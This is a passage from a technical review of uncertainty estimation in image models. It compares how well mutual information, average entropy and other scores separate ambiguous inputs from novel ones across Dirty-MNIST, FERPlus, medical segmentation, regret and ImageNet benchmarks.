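Inoshita and Ueno also compared novel inputs directly with ambiguous ones, which the headline results on Dirty-MNIST do not. MI had an AUROC of 0.424 for damaged images against ambiguous faces, meaning that the ambiguous face had the higher MI in about 58% of pairs. The confidence of a single network did worse, at 0.376. In versions of the test with more repetitions or more kinds of damage, the AUROC for MI was between 0.43 and 0.49, still below chance. Their routing rule rejects images with high MI and passes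 them to a person. When set to reject 70% of the damaged images, it keeps 18% of the ambiguous faces, compared with 9.8% using the single network's confidence and 30% using random rejection.

The results therefore support the claim that the two scores differ slightly in what they detect best, but not that they separate ambiguous inputs from novel ones. Inoshita and Ueno argue that two thresholds can separate these inputs where no single threshold can. In principle they can, but only if ambiguous and novel inputs occupy different regions when the two scores are plotted against each other, and an AUROC below 0.5 shows that MI does not separate them in this way.

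A correlation of zero between MI and disagreement may be too strict a target, though. Ambiguous photographs are usually rare in natural training sets, as Mucsányi and colleagues point out for ImageNet, whereas half of Dirty-MNIST is ambiguous. A network may therefore have learned less about ambiguous faces than about clear ones, and some of the 0.586 correlation could reflect real epistemic uncertainty. That would not justify ranking an ambiguous face above a badly damaged one by MI.

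Training on majority labels could also distort the ambiguity score. If the true odds for a type of face are 60 to 40, the majority of ten votes goes to the more likely emotion about 73% of the time (with ties broken at random), so the network learns odds of 73 to 27. This hardly affects how faces rank by ambiguity, since faces with more even true odds still get more even learned odds. Inoshita and Ueno also trained a single network on the full vote shares, and it reached a correlation of 0.671 with disagreement, barely higher than the ensemble's 0.657.

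That network's AUROC for damaged images was only 0.526. An ambiguity score isn't supposed to detect novelty, though Inoshita and Ueno treat the network's failure to do so as a weakness. The network's score correlates better with disagreement than the ensemble's average entropy does and has almost no response to damage, so it is closer to a pure ambiguity score. It could work well alongside a separate novelty detector.

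### Outlines drawn by several experts

Image segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, for example "nodule" or "healthy tissue" in a lung scan. Several doctors outline the same nodule, and the pixels where their outlines differ count as ambiguous. For novelty, researchers use scans that differ from the training scans. Every pixel gets an ambiguity score and a novelty score, so each score forms a map of the image.

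Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *ValUES*, turned this into a general test. They compared each score's map with the map of the experts' disagreement using the normalized cross-correlation (NCC), which is 1 if the two maps are perfectly correlated and 0 if they are uncorrelated. To test novelty detection, they reduced each score's map to one number and computed the AUROC for separating shifted images from ordinary ones.

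Kahl and colleagues found that adding up the uncertainty of all pixels gives a number that grows with the size of the object, so a detector could flag large nodules as novel because they are large. They tried alternatives, such as using only the most uncertain patch of the image. On one of their lung tests, switching between these alternatives changed the results more than varying other parts of the method, such as the type of network.

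Kahl and colleagues used three kinds of data. The first was a set of artificial spheres and cubes with blurred borders. The second was LIDC-IDRI, a collection of chest scans in which four experts had outlined each selected nodule. Its novel scans showed nodules with a different texture, or malignant nodules when the training set had only benign ones. The third was street scenes, with training images from the video game GTA5 and novel images from real cities. These scenes had no disagreeing experts, so the researchers randomly changed some labels, for example from "car" to a second car class, with a probability of one third.

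| Question | Answer if the scores separate | Artificial shapes | Lung scans | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ambiguity score detect ambiguity? | Yes | Yes | Partially | Partially |
| Does the novelty score detect ambiguity? | No | No | Often yes | No |
| Does the novelty score detect novelty? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the ambiguity score detect novelty? | No | Depends on ambiguity in the data | Partially | Mostly not |

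The scores separated best on artificial data and worst on the lung scans, the only set with real expert disagreement. Novelty scores detected shifted images better than ambiguity scores on all three sets, and by a wider margin when the ordinary images were more ambiguous. This pattern would be expected if clean test sets hide the confusion between ambiguity and novelty. The "no" in the last row is debatable because an ambiguity score has no correct value on a novel input.

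Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, argue that random label changes are a poor stand-in for ambiguity because a simple hand-written rule could predict them perfectly. They instead used three medical collections with real disagreement: the lung scans, MRI scans of throat tumours with four outlines each, and photographs of the retina with five. Their novel images were artificially degraded scans or, for the retina, photographs taken with two other cameras.

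The ambiguity in the lung scans depends heavily on which images are selected. Kahl and colleagues kept only nodules that all four experts had outlined, and found disagreement mostly at the borders. Christensen and colleagues cut the scans into flat slices and kept those that at least one expert had marked, so most of the disagreement was about whether there was a nodule.

#### A proxy for entanglement

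Christensen and colleagues call two scores entangled when they do not cleanly represent separate sources of uncertainty. To compare methods, they defined a proxy, Δ. For each task, U_c is the performance of the score that theory recommends and U_i is the performance of the other one. For novelty detection, U_c is the AUROC of MI. For ambiguity, it is the NCC of average entropy with the experts' disagreement. Then

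Δ = s · (arctan(U_c / U_i) − π/4) / (π/4),

where s is 1 if a higher performance figure is better and −1 if a lower one is. If both scores do equally well, the ratio is 1, its arctangent is π/4 and Δ is 0. A positive Δ means that the recommended score does better. (One sentence of the paper states this the wrong way round, but the formula and the plots agree with each other.)

The FERPlus correlations of 0.657 and 0.586 would give a Δ of 0.07, and the AUROCs of 0.599 and 0.587 for damaged images a Δ of 0.01. Values for novelty and ambiguity are not comparable, however, because the scale is uneven. Christensen and colleagues give Δ a range of −1 to 1, but a perfect novelty score, with an AUROC of 1, paired with an ambiguity score at chance has a ratio of 2 and a Δ of only 0.41. A pair with an NCC of 0.6 for the ambiguity score and 0 for the novelty score has a Δ of 1. Christensen and colleagues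 also warn that Δ does not measure statistical dependence between the scores, and they use it only to compare methods on the same task.

They tested 19 combinations of a method for ambiguity with a method for epistemic uncertainty, training each five times. In most cases the recommended score did better than the other one. Ensembles of five networks had the best performance and Δ overall. The table gives average ranks among the 19 combinations over three tasks (novelty detection, ambiguity and calibration) for ordinary softmax networks, where 1 is best.

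| Source of the epistemic score | Performance rank: lung, throat, retina | Δ rank: lung, throat, retina |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 4.8, 1.6, 2.5 | 6.4, 4.8, 5.0 |
| Dropout (one network, randomly switching off parts) | 10.5, 4.3, 5.4 | 9.9, 8.4, 10.2 |
| SWAG (one network, weights sampled around the end of training) | 9.3, 5.3, 8.4 | 8.3, 7.9, 12.3 |

Christensen and colleagues suggest that separately trained networks differ more from each other than variants of a single network do, which gives MI more to measure. If the scores were fully separate, the method for ambiguity should not affect novelty detection either. But it did for methods other than ensembles, most visibly on the lung scans.

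In every combination with an epistemic method, MI averaged less than a fifth of the average entropy, so total uncertainty was almost the same as the ambiguity score. MI's small size does not by itself lower its AUROC for novelty, but it means that total uncertainty adds little beyond the ambiguity score when used for calibration. Christensen and colleagues tried multiplying MI by a constant before adding it to the average entropy, but this did not help.

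## Choosing novel inputs and what detecting them shows

Researchers have used clothes, house numbers, damaged faces and scans of unusual nodules as novel inputs. These have little in common except that the network did not train on anything like them. A detector can pick out each kind in a different way, and some of those ways are unrelated to what the network still has to learn.

### Images from another dataset

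Two datasets usually differ in much more than their classes, because their creators selected, cropped and saved the images differently. For example, Fashion-MNIST images are brighter on average than MNIST images, so a detector can identify many of the clothing images by brightness alone.

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested how well a simple linear classifier could identify an image's source. The classifier had to distinguish images in APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs whose ages several people had guessed, from other images. It used features from a network trained to estimate age.

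| Images to tell apart from APPA-REAL faces | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Photographs of places | 0.997 |
| Photographs from ImageNet | 0.995 |
| Drawings, dolls, statues and animals with faces, from the web | 0.983 |
| Ordinary photographs of one person's face, from the web | 0.936 |

The last row is the control. These people's ages can be estimated too, so they aren't novel for the task, yet the classifier recognized them by their source in most pairs. The features also separated the ordinary web faces from the drawings, dolls and animals, with an AUROC of 0.956. A high AUROC for novelty therefore doesn't show whether a score detected the images' source or their novelty for the task. Here the uncertainty scores used little of either, since the methods that Paplhám and colleagues tested reached only 0.480 to 0.675 on the drawings, dolls and animals.

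Average performance on a very different dataset can also hide failures. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested ImageNet networks on photographs of textures. On striped textures, every score they computed from the networks' outputs did about as well as chance.

### New classes from a similar source

Taking the novel images from a similar source removes many of these traces. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 and comes from the same larger collection, but has different classes. Backgrounds can still make novel images easier to detect, because a network trained on cats and dogs could flag airplanes by the sky behind them.

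The opposite problem is that the network may never have learned a feature that separates the new class from an old one. For example, a network can learn to tell cats from trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They scored novelty by the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the center of the nearest class, relative to that class's spread, and is closely related to feature density. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance.

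The features that help detect novel images vary with the images. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that worked best for each novel dataset, which raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than ten points on average. For one network, the directions that worked best for new object classes worsened detection of textures and of photographs of plants and animals. A good result on one novel dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method will work well on another.

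The boundary between old and new classes can also be unclear. CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, which many people would place among CIFAR-10's cars or trucks if they had to choose, so these images are both novel and ambiguous. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a worse case, in which the novel set of a widely used benchmark included a class from the training data. The AUROC was 0.326, meaning the detector usually rated the "novel" images as more familiar than the known ones. Removing the error from the test protocol raised the AUROC to 0.911.

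### Corrupted copies of familiar images

ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other damage, at five levels of severity. Mucsányi and colleagues used all its corruptions at severity two as the novel half of their test and clean photographs as the other half. Both halves come from the same source and show the same classes, so a detector can't rely on differences in camera or subject, but it can still learn what the damage looks like. The Mahalanobis method was trained to detect corruptions at severity two and performed best at that level, but its advantage disappeared at severity three.

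Corruption also changes how ambiguous an input is, which is what the ambiguity score should measure. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a single measurement x tells them apart. It equals 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The log odds of a cat given x are then 2x/σ². With σ = 0.5, an input with x = 1 is a cat with probability 0.9997. If corruption raises σ to 2, that probability falls to 0.62, and the entropy is 0.66 nats. More training would not remove that entropy, because the input no longer contains the information needed to reduce it.

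The damaged readings are also unfamiliar. Readings above 3 or below −3 almost never occur in the clean data but make up about 18% of the damaged data. A network trained on clean data has to extrapolate to classify them, which raises both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Damaging photographs to make them novel can also make them more ambiguous, which can mislead a test in two ways. First, a score that responds only to ambiguity can seem to detect novelty. If damage makes a random 40% of photographs more ambiguous than any clean one and leaves the ambiguity of the rest unchanged, such a score gets an AUROC of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. Second, a good ambiguity score that rises on damaged photographs can seem to respond to novelty, when it is correctly measuring their added ambiguity.

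Researchers have used degraded images to test for both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) found that their uncertainty score rose with the strength of the damage, and they took this as evidence that the score is aleatoric. They also had a second piece of evidence, that the score changed little on images from unseen datasets. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, however, a score that rises on damaged images counts as good at epistemic uncertainty. Michael Kirchhof and Seong Joon Oh co-wrote both papers.

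#### Controls for lost evidence

The direct control is to have new labellers, who have not seen the clean originals, label the damaged copies. If their votes on a blurred photograph are as unanimous as the votes on the clean one, the photograph is novel without being more ambiguous. If their votes are more spread out, it is both novel and more ambiguous, so it should not count as a purely novel input. With about 51 votes per image, as in CIFAR-10H, labelling 1,000 photographs with one kind of damage at five severities would take about 255,000 votes, half the number in CIFAR-10H.

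When Mucsányi and colleagues compare scores with human ambiguity on damaged photographs, they reuse people's votes on the clean originals. They stop at severity two because stronger damage might change the votes, but they do not measure this effect. Severity two already lowers the classifier's accuracy by 27%, and without new votes it is unclear how much of this loss people would share.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses image damage to produce ambiguous labels. As the damage becomes more severe, evidence for the true class weakens and features of other classes become more prominent. In some settings, the resulting label distributions are statistically closer to human disagreement than those of earlier synthetic methods. Damage can therefore plausibly make images ambiguous, which makes it a doubtful source of purely novel inputs. However,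 similar overall distributions do not show how people's votes on a particular photograph change when it is blurred.

Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data can remove, so an easier check is to train a second network on damaged photographs with their correct labels and measure its entropy on new damaged photographs. Any uncertainty that disappears was epistemic. The remaining entropy is only an upper estimate of the ambiguity, because the second network will be imperfect too.

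It is also unclear whether a network should flag a damaged photograph at all. A network can be justified in confidently recognizing a blurred cat, but the benchmark counts its low uncertainty as a missed detection. Li and colleagues showed that detecting new classes can conflict with recognizing altered images of old ones. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while pushing it to be maximally uncertain on a set of outside images. This improved the detection of most sets of new classes, but accuracy on altered images of the old classes fell by more than 10%.

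### Whether detectors answer the right question

Besides objecting to the choice of novel data, Li and colleagues argue that training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn what separates them from everything else. Scores computed from its outputs measure uncertainty about which familiar label to assign, and scores computed from its features measure whether those features are unusual. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from outside the familiar classes.

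Li and colleagues tested directly whether output scores separate ambiguous inputs from novel ones. They compared ImageNet photographs that have several correct labels according to ImageNet-ReaL with photographs of classes outside ImageNet, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. Most experiments of the Dirty-MNIST type mix the ambiguous inputs with clear ones, so they don't measure this separately. The low AUROC agrees with the reasoning behind DDU, which doesn't use softmax entropy to detect novelty.

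Their argument about density affects DDU more. Suppose familiar inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 and novel inputs come from one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that knows the familiar curve exactly flags numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging only large numbers gives 0.921, because novel inputs are rarely far below 0. The best possible score is the ratio of the novel density to the familiar density, and a model of the familiar data gives only the familiar density. On the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class and then gradually replaced the covariances with the identity matrix. The Gaussians fit the training data less and less well, but novelty detection improved at every step.

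They also argue that MI cannot measure novelty. With unlimited training data, only one setting of the model's weights stays plausible, so all plausible models agree and MI is zero for every input, even though novel inputs still exist. To illustrate this, they trained one linear layer on fixed features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and detection of novel inputs got worse as the training set grew.

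Unlimited data settle only the parts of a model that the data bear on. Suppose a two-class model has log odds w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. Any amount of such data fixes w₁ but leaves w₂ as uncertain as before, say with a standard deviation of 1. For a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 5, the log odds have a standard deviation of 5. Half of the plausible models are then more than 96% sure of one class, and they split evenly over which class it is. MI stays high on this input however much of the same data is added. A linear layer on features that vary in every direction has no such undetermined weights, which probably explains the collapse that Li and colleagues saw. A whole network has far more freedom, so two networks can classify every digit the same way and still disagree on every image of a shoe.

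This reply defends the idea of epistemic uncertainty better than it defends current methods. If every member of an ensemble ignores the features that separate dogs from cats, they will all call the dog a cat. Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes helps, since it gives networks more features to work with. But for the largest network they tested, a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and novel inputs still had an AUROC below 0.95 on new ImageNet-like classes. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong, because feature density is a nonlinear function of the features and a detector based on it could do better than a linear classifier. They are right, though, that nothing in ordinary training makes plausible models disagree on novel inputs, so whether they do has to be tested.

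### Regret

Paplhám and colleagues propose *regret* as a target for epistemic uncertainty that needs no novel inputs. The regret on an input is the model's expected loss minus that of the best possible predictor, which knows the true label probabilities.

Suppose 90% of people call a picture a cat and 10% call it a dog, and a network gives cat a probability of 0.55. With the log loss, another name for the cross-entropy loss, the network's expected loss is

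−0.9 ln 0.55 − 0.1 ln 0.45 = 0.618 nats.

The best predictor outputs 0.9, and its expected loss is the entropy of the votes, 0.325. The regret is the network's expected loss minus this entropy, which is 0.293. A better-trained network could avoid the regret, but no predictor can avoid the entropy, because it comes from the ambiguity of the input.

MI estimates expected regret. Suppose two networks output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and the truth is equally likely to be either output. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an expected loss of 0.693, while the best predictor has an expected loss of 0.325. The expected regret is the difference, 0.368, which equals the ensemble's MI. Paplhám and colleagues note that this identity holds for any Bayesian model, as long as the probabilities it assigns to the possible truths are correct. Comparing MI with actual regret therefore tests whether MI estimates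 what it is meant to estimate.

#### Fourteen methods on four tasks

Paplhám and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with one label, and used the CIFAR-10H votes on the test images as the true probabilities. They tested the epistemic score of each of 14 methods on the same four tasks.

- **Regret.** Accept the test images in order of increasing score and track the average regret of those accepted so far. A good score leaves the images with high regret until last.
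- **Selective prediction.** Do the same with the total expected loss, including the part due to ambiguity.
- **Novelty detection.** Separate CIFAR-10 test images from CIFAR-100 (near) and from digits, house numbers, textures and places (far).
- **Active learning.** Start with 1,000 labelled images, add the 1,000 with the highest score in each of nine rounds, and average the accuracy of the retrained networks.

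The table shows where six of the methods ranked among the 14, with the log loss for the first two tasks.

| Method | Regret | Selective prediction | Novelty, near | Novelty, far | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| SWAG | 2 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| SNGP | 3 | 6 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Bayesian neural network | 4 | 3 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| DDU | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
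| Ensemble of five networks | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ensembles were best at active learning and at detecting near novelty but only average on regret. DDU was excellent at detecting novelty but almost last at active learning, with an average accuracy of 67.3%. An ordinary network reached 77.6% with randomly chosen images. DDU's different network may explain part of that gap, but its poor result contrasts sharply with its success in the pool full of ambiguous digits.

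Across all 14 methods, the Spearman correlation between the regret and novelty rankings was 0.18 for near images and 0.04 for far images. The regret and active learning rankings also had a correlation of 0.18. Chance differences between training runs can't explain these low correlations, because two runs of the regret task ranked the methods almost identically (0.93). The selective prediction ranking was the exception, correlating with the regret ranking at 0.96.

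The tasks give different results because different scores solve them. The ideal novelty score, the ratio of densities, doesn't involve labels at all. A novel image has no regret if the network classifies it perfectly, and a common kind of image has high regret if the network is overconfident on it. In active learning, the most useful images to label are those that would improve the network's answers on *other* images, so labeling a freak image with a large regret may help little. Paplhám and colleagues tested this on seven other image collections, from fields such as microscopy and forestry, whose training images also have several human labels. Choosing images by their true regret did about as well as random choice, or worse, and choosing them by ordinary entropy generally worked better.

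Selective prediction and regret can disagree too. If people split evenly between cat and dog and the network does the same, the loss is 0.69 nats and the regret is 0. If everyone says cat and the network gives cat a probability of 0.55, the loss and the regret are both 0.60 nats. Selective prediction rejects the evenly split image first, while the regret task first rejects the one everyone calls a cat. The two tasks agreed on CIFAR-10H because total loss and regret ranked its images in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.99).

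That agreement limits how much the regret results show about epistemic scores. On CIFAR-10H, regret is highest on the ambiguous images, with a typical correlation of 0.87 between vote entropy and regret. Training on single labels encourages this. If the votes split 60 to 40 and the network has learned to give the majority class a probability of 0.95, the regret is 0.56 nats. An ambiguity score can therefore predict regret without measuring ignorance. For 13 of the 14 methods, all but DDU, the *aleatoric* score ranked the images by regret better than the epistemic score did, although the difference was negligible for the evidential network.

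The top-ranked method also depends on the loss. The evidential network ranked first under the log loss and 13th under the Brier loss, which squares the errors in the probabilities. Without the rescaling that removes differences in the size of the regret, it ranked last under the log loss, because its regrets were very large even though it ordered them well. The novelty and regret rankings agreed better on the face photographs than on CIFAR-10H, at 0.64 for near and 0.47 for far images. The lack of agreement on CIFAR-10H therefore doesn't hold on every dataset, but it is a reason not to assume that one task can stand in for another.

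Regret can't replace the novelty test. Computing it requires true label probabilities, which don't exist for a shoe shown to a digit classifier, and all the images in the regret task came from familiar classes. Damaged photographs could connect the two tests. If people labelled them, their votes would provide label probabilities for images unfamiliar to the network, and researchers could check whether a score rises with the regret on those images or only with the damage.

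## The 2024 ImageNet benchmark of paired uncertainty estimates

Dirty-MNIST has ten classes, tiny images and artificially generated ambiguous inputs, so results on it may not carry over to ordinary photographs. Most earlier work on separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty also used small datasets, and researchers often judged success from plots. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) compared several methods and found that ensembles separated the two best overall. In 2024, Mucsányi and colleagues tested nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and measured the separation numerically. They concluded that no existing method produces two estimates that each track only one kind of uncertainty.

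### The methods and the tasks

Twelve of the methods are *distributional*, meaning they produce a whole set of possible class probabilities for each image, as an ensemble does. The other seven are *deterministic* and give a single score for each image.

| Family | Methods | Where the uncertainty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles and dropout | Deep ensemble, shallow ensemble, MC dropout | Several predictions, from separate networks, from several output layers on one network, or from one network with random parts switched off |
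| Bell curves over weights | SWAG, Laplace approximation | Predictions from weights drawn around the trained ones |
| Gaussian processes | GP, SNGP | A last layer that becomes less certain away from the training data; SNGP adds spectral normalization |
| Predicted noise | HET, HET-XL, HetClassNN | A network that predicts how noisy its own raw outputs or features are |
| Evidential | EDL, PostNet | A Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities |
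| Error prediction | Loss prediction, correctness prediction | An extra output that learns to forecast the network's loss, or whether its answer is right |
| Distance in feature space | DUQ, Mahalanobis, DDU | How far an image's features lie from those of the training images |
| Softmax | Plain network, temperature scaling | The ordinary output probabilities, with or without a correction for overconfidence |

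The first five families are the distributional ones.

On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues started from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 50 epochs with each method. The plain network reached 78.5% accuracy. They left out DUQ because it needed too much memory and was unstable, so the ImageNet results cover eighteen methods. On CIFAR-10 they trained a wide residual network from scratch, usually for 200 epochs. They ran the final settings of each method with five random seeds, and the whole benchmark took 1.5 years of computing time on one type of graphics card.

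The researchers used an automatic search to choose the settings for each method whose uncertainty score best predicted the classifier's errors. Errors come from ambiguity as well as ignorance, so the search favored settings that measured total uncertainty well. It could have passed over settings that separated the two sources better but predicted errors slightly less well.

Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen ways to turn a distributional method's set of predictions into a score, including predictive entropy, average entropy, MI, the variance of the probabilities, and one minus the highest probability. For most tasks they reported whichever worked best for each method. This gives the distributional methods more chances to do well than the deterministic ones, and the score that produced a good result is often not the one recommended for the task on theoretical grounds.

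Of the thirteen tasks, only one measures novelty detection and four concern ambiguity. The other eight measure accuracy, calibration, and how well a score can be used to identify wrong answers or choose which images to leave unanswered. The benchmark tests separation in an additional analysis.

### Ranking images by average entropy and by MI

For the main test, Mucsányi and colleagues computed the average entropy and the MI of the predictions that a distributional method gives for each test image, such as five for a deep ensemble or 30 for SWAG. They then measured the Spearman correlation between the two scores over all the images. They chose Spearman's coefficient over an ordinary correlation because it detects any relationship in which one score rises with the other, even if it isn't linear.

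On ImageNet, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve distributional methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for every method except the shallow ensemble, which also had the lowest correlation on ImageNet. The 0.93 bound is from the revised version of November 2024. The conference proceedings version gives 0.88, which doesn't change the conclusion.

These coefficients are easier to interpret as the chance that the two scores rank a random pair of images in the same order. The table gives this probability, assuming that the scores follow a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling.

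| Spearman correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 55% |
| 0.45 | 65% |
| 0.78 | 79% |
| 0.93 | 89% |
| 0.99 | 96% |

At a correlation of 0.99, the second score adds almost nothing to the first. At 0.78, the two scores rank about one pair of inputs in five differently, so the second may add some separate information, but the correlation doesn't show whether the disagreements are useful or random.

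The strong correlations on ImageNet remained when Mucsányi and colleagues replaced MI with the variance of the predicted probabilities, another common measure of epistemic uncertainty. Ordinary correlations were often high too, with PostNet the clearest exception.

#### The Bregman decomposition

The entropy identity uses only the model's own predictions, whereas the *Bregman decomposition* splits the model's expected loss under the true label probabilities into three parts. With the log loss, the first part is the entropy of the true probabilities. The second is the average divergence of the individual predictions from a central prediction, where divergence is the extra loss from predicting one set of probabilities when another is true. The third, the *bias*, is the divergence of the central prediction from the true probabilities.

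Suppose the true odds of cat and dog are 90 to 10, and two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling gives the central prediction, (0.5, 0.5).

| Part of the expected loss | Value in nats |
|---|---|
| Aleatoric: entropy of the true odds | 0.325 |
| Epistemic: average divergence of the networks from the central prediction | 0.511 |
| Bias: divergence of the central prediction from the true odds | 0.368 |
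| Total: average expected loss of the two networks | 1.204 |

The epistemic part and the bias add up to the networks' average regret, 0.879. Bias is the error that the networks share, so no measure of disagreement can reveal it.

In practice, users of a classifier don't know the true label probabilities, so Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the aleatoric part by the average entropy of the predictions, as in the entropy identity. On both datasets, this estimate's correlation with the epistemic part was similar to its correlation with MI. That was likely, because the epistemic part and MI both measure disagreement between the same predictions.

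### Detecting damaged photographs

The second test uses the AUROC to measure how well any score separates clean ImageNet photographs from those corrupted at severity two.

The Mahalanobis method came first and DDU came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. Both methods fit one Gaussian per class to the network's features, but they differ in what they do next.

The Mahalanobis method uses the features of several layers and one covariance matrix for all the classes. It changes each image slightly to make it look more familiar, which tends to widen the gap between familiar and novel images. A small classifier then learns from a mixture of clean and damaged photographs how much weight to give each layer. Mucsányi and colleagues trained this classifier with damage at severity two, the same level as in the test, and used novel examples to train no other method in the benchmark. DDU uses only the last layer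 before the output, has a separate covariance matrix for each class, and is fitted without damaged photographs.

The Mahalanobis score therefore led mostly because it was trained on the kind of novelty that the test contains. Most scores improved steadily as the damage became more severe, but the Mahalanobis score improved less. The shallow and deep ensembles overtook it at severity three, and it did worse than the plain network's score at severities four and five.

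DDU's last place is weak evidence against feature density in general. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features in its last layer, and ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, so DDU's per-class covariance matrices need a correction, as they did in the active-learning test. The Mahalanobis method avoids this problem by pooling the classes. Damage of this kind may also leave the last layer's features close to those of clean photographs, since networks learn to ignore small changes that don't affect the class. On ImageNet, the benchmark did not test DDU with new classes of object, the kind of novelty that Mukhoti and colleagues had mostly used.

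On ImageNet, the scores that theory recommends for novelty did poorly at detecting damaged photographs. Average entropy almost always beat mutual information (MI), and in the Gaussian process without spectral normalization it clearly did so at every severity. With dropout, the measures of disagreement matched the others at low severity but fell behind as the damage increased. The shallow ensemble was the best distributional method on this task, but when Mucsányi and colleagues restricted it to MI, it did no better than the plain network.

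The paper takes the success of average entropy as another sign that the two scores are entangled. Some of that success could be legitimate, because damage can also make a photograph more ambiguous.

The AUROC also pools clear and ambiguous photographs, so it doesn't compare ambiguous photographs with novel ones. The benchmark could have made this comparison directly, since the human labels identify the ambiguous photographs, but it bases its conclusions about separation on the correlations instead.

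### Matching human disagreement

For ambiguity, the benchmark measured each score's rank correlation with the entropy of the ImageNet-ReaL labels, which it treated as the ground truth. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.46 for almost every method. The exception was the Mahalanobis score, whose correlation was near zero.

A score of 0.46 is hard to judge because ties in the labels keep the highest possible score below 1. If the maximum is only about 0.6, as it could be with the final labels alone, the best methods come fairly close to it. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that the methods are far from the maximum, since some consistently outperform others, but this only shows that the weaker methods have room to improve.

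The range may also be narrow because all the scores come from networks that began with the same trained weights. Many of the same photographs are probably difficult for all of these networks, and methods that turn similar outputs into scores in different ways can't rank the images very differently.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested whether a score separates photographs that people labeled unanimously from those they disagreed on, which avoids relying on exact degrees of disagreement. This changed the ranking of the methods considerably on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10, which has about 51 votes per image, it changed only the position of MC dropout. The difference may arise because the ImageNet label entropies are too coarse to give a stable ranking, though the two label sets also differ in how people gave their answers.

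MI did notably well on the ambiguity task, although a pure novelty score should ignore ambiguity. Average entropy did well on the damaged photographs, so each score did well on the task meant for the other.

#### The other tasks and the two datasets

Most methods did about equally well on the tasks that concern total uncertainty. Most stayed within 0.014 of the plain network's AUROC in predicting whether the ImageNet classifier's answer was right. The two evidential methods did considerably better but had less accurate classifiers, and their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required similar accuracy. They then removed the most uncertain images in steps and measured accuracy on the rest, which averaged above 0.91 for every method except Mahalanobis, which detects damage but doesn't distinguish hard clean photographs from easy ones. The best methods were again different for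 calibration, where the Laplace approximation and temperature scaling improved sharply on the plain network.

Results on small images poorly predicted results on large ones. The table gives the rank correlation between the methods' order on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet for five of the thirteen tasks.

| Task | Correlation between the two orders |
|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.610 |
| Predicting wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.515 |
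| Detecting damaged images | 0.368 |
| Separating unanimous from disputed images | 0.292 |
| Rank correlation with human disagreement | 0.084 |

Nine of the thirteen correlations were 0.5 or lower, including those for the two tasks closest to separating ambiguity from novelty. SWAG and loss prediction, for example, matched human disagreement worse than the plain network did on ImageNet but were among the best methods on CIFAR-10. The two datasets also differed in network, training and labelling, so the results don't support a firm conclusion about image size itself. It is still risky to choose a method on Dirty-MNIST or CIFAR-10 and expect the same ranking on larger photographs.

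The high correlation between average entropy and MI, by contrast, appeared on both datasets.

### How much correlation the data make inevitable

Even perfect estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would correlate if the true uncertainties did. Mucsányi and colleagues expect the true uncertainties to correlate on ImageNet, because ambiguous photographs are rare there and networks therefore have higher epistemic uncertainty about them.

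To estimate how strong this effect is, the researchers kept each method's Bregman epistemic part and replaced its estimated ambiguity with the entropy of the human labels. The correlation between the epistemic part and the label entropy was at most 0.45 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the highest correlation was 0.39, for SWAG, whose two estimated scores had a correlation above 0.99. The researchers concluded that the data explain only part of the correlation between the estimated scores and that the rest is a fault of the decomposition formulas.

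This comparison is less decisive than the gap between 0.45 and 0.78 suggests. The 0.78 is a correlation between two scores computed from the same predictions, with hardly any ties. The 0.45 involves human labels, which have many ties and some careless answers, and both lower any correlation with them. Even the scores meant to measure ambiguity reached only 0.46 against the same labels. An epistemic score identical to the best ambiguity score would therefore also correlate with the labels at about 0.46, and the method would give it a low "inevitable" level.

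SWAG on CIFAR-10 comes close to this case. Its average entropy and epistemic score rank the images almost identically, so both must correlate similarly with the human votes. The 0.39 therefore mostly measures how well one ranking matches the votes, and is weak evidence of how two true uncertainties are related.

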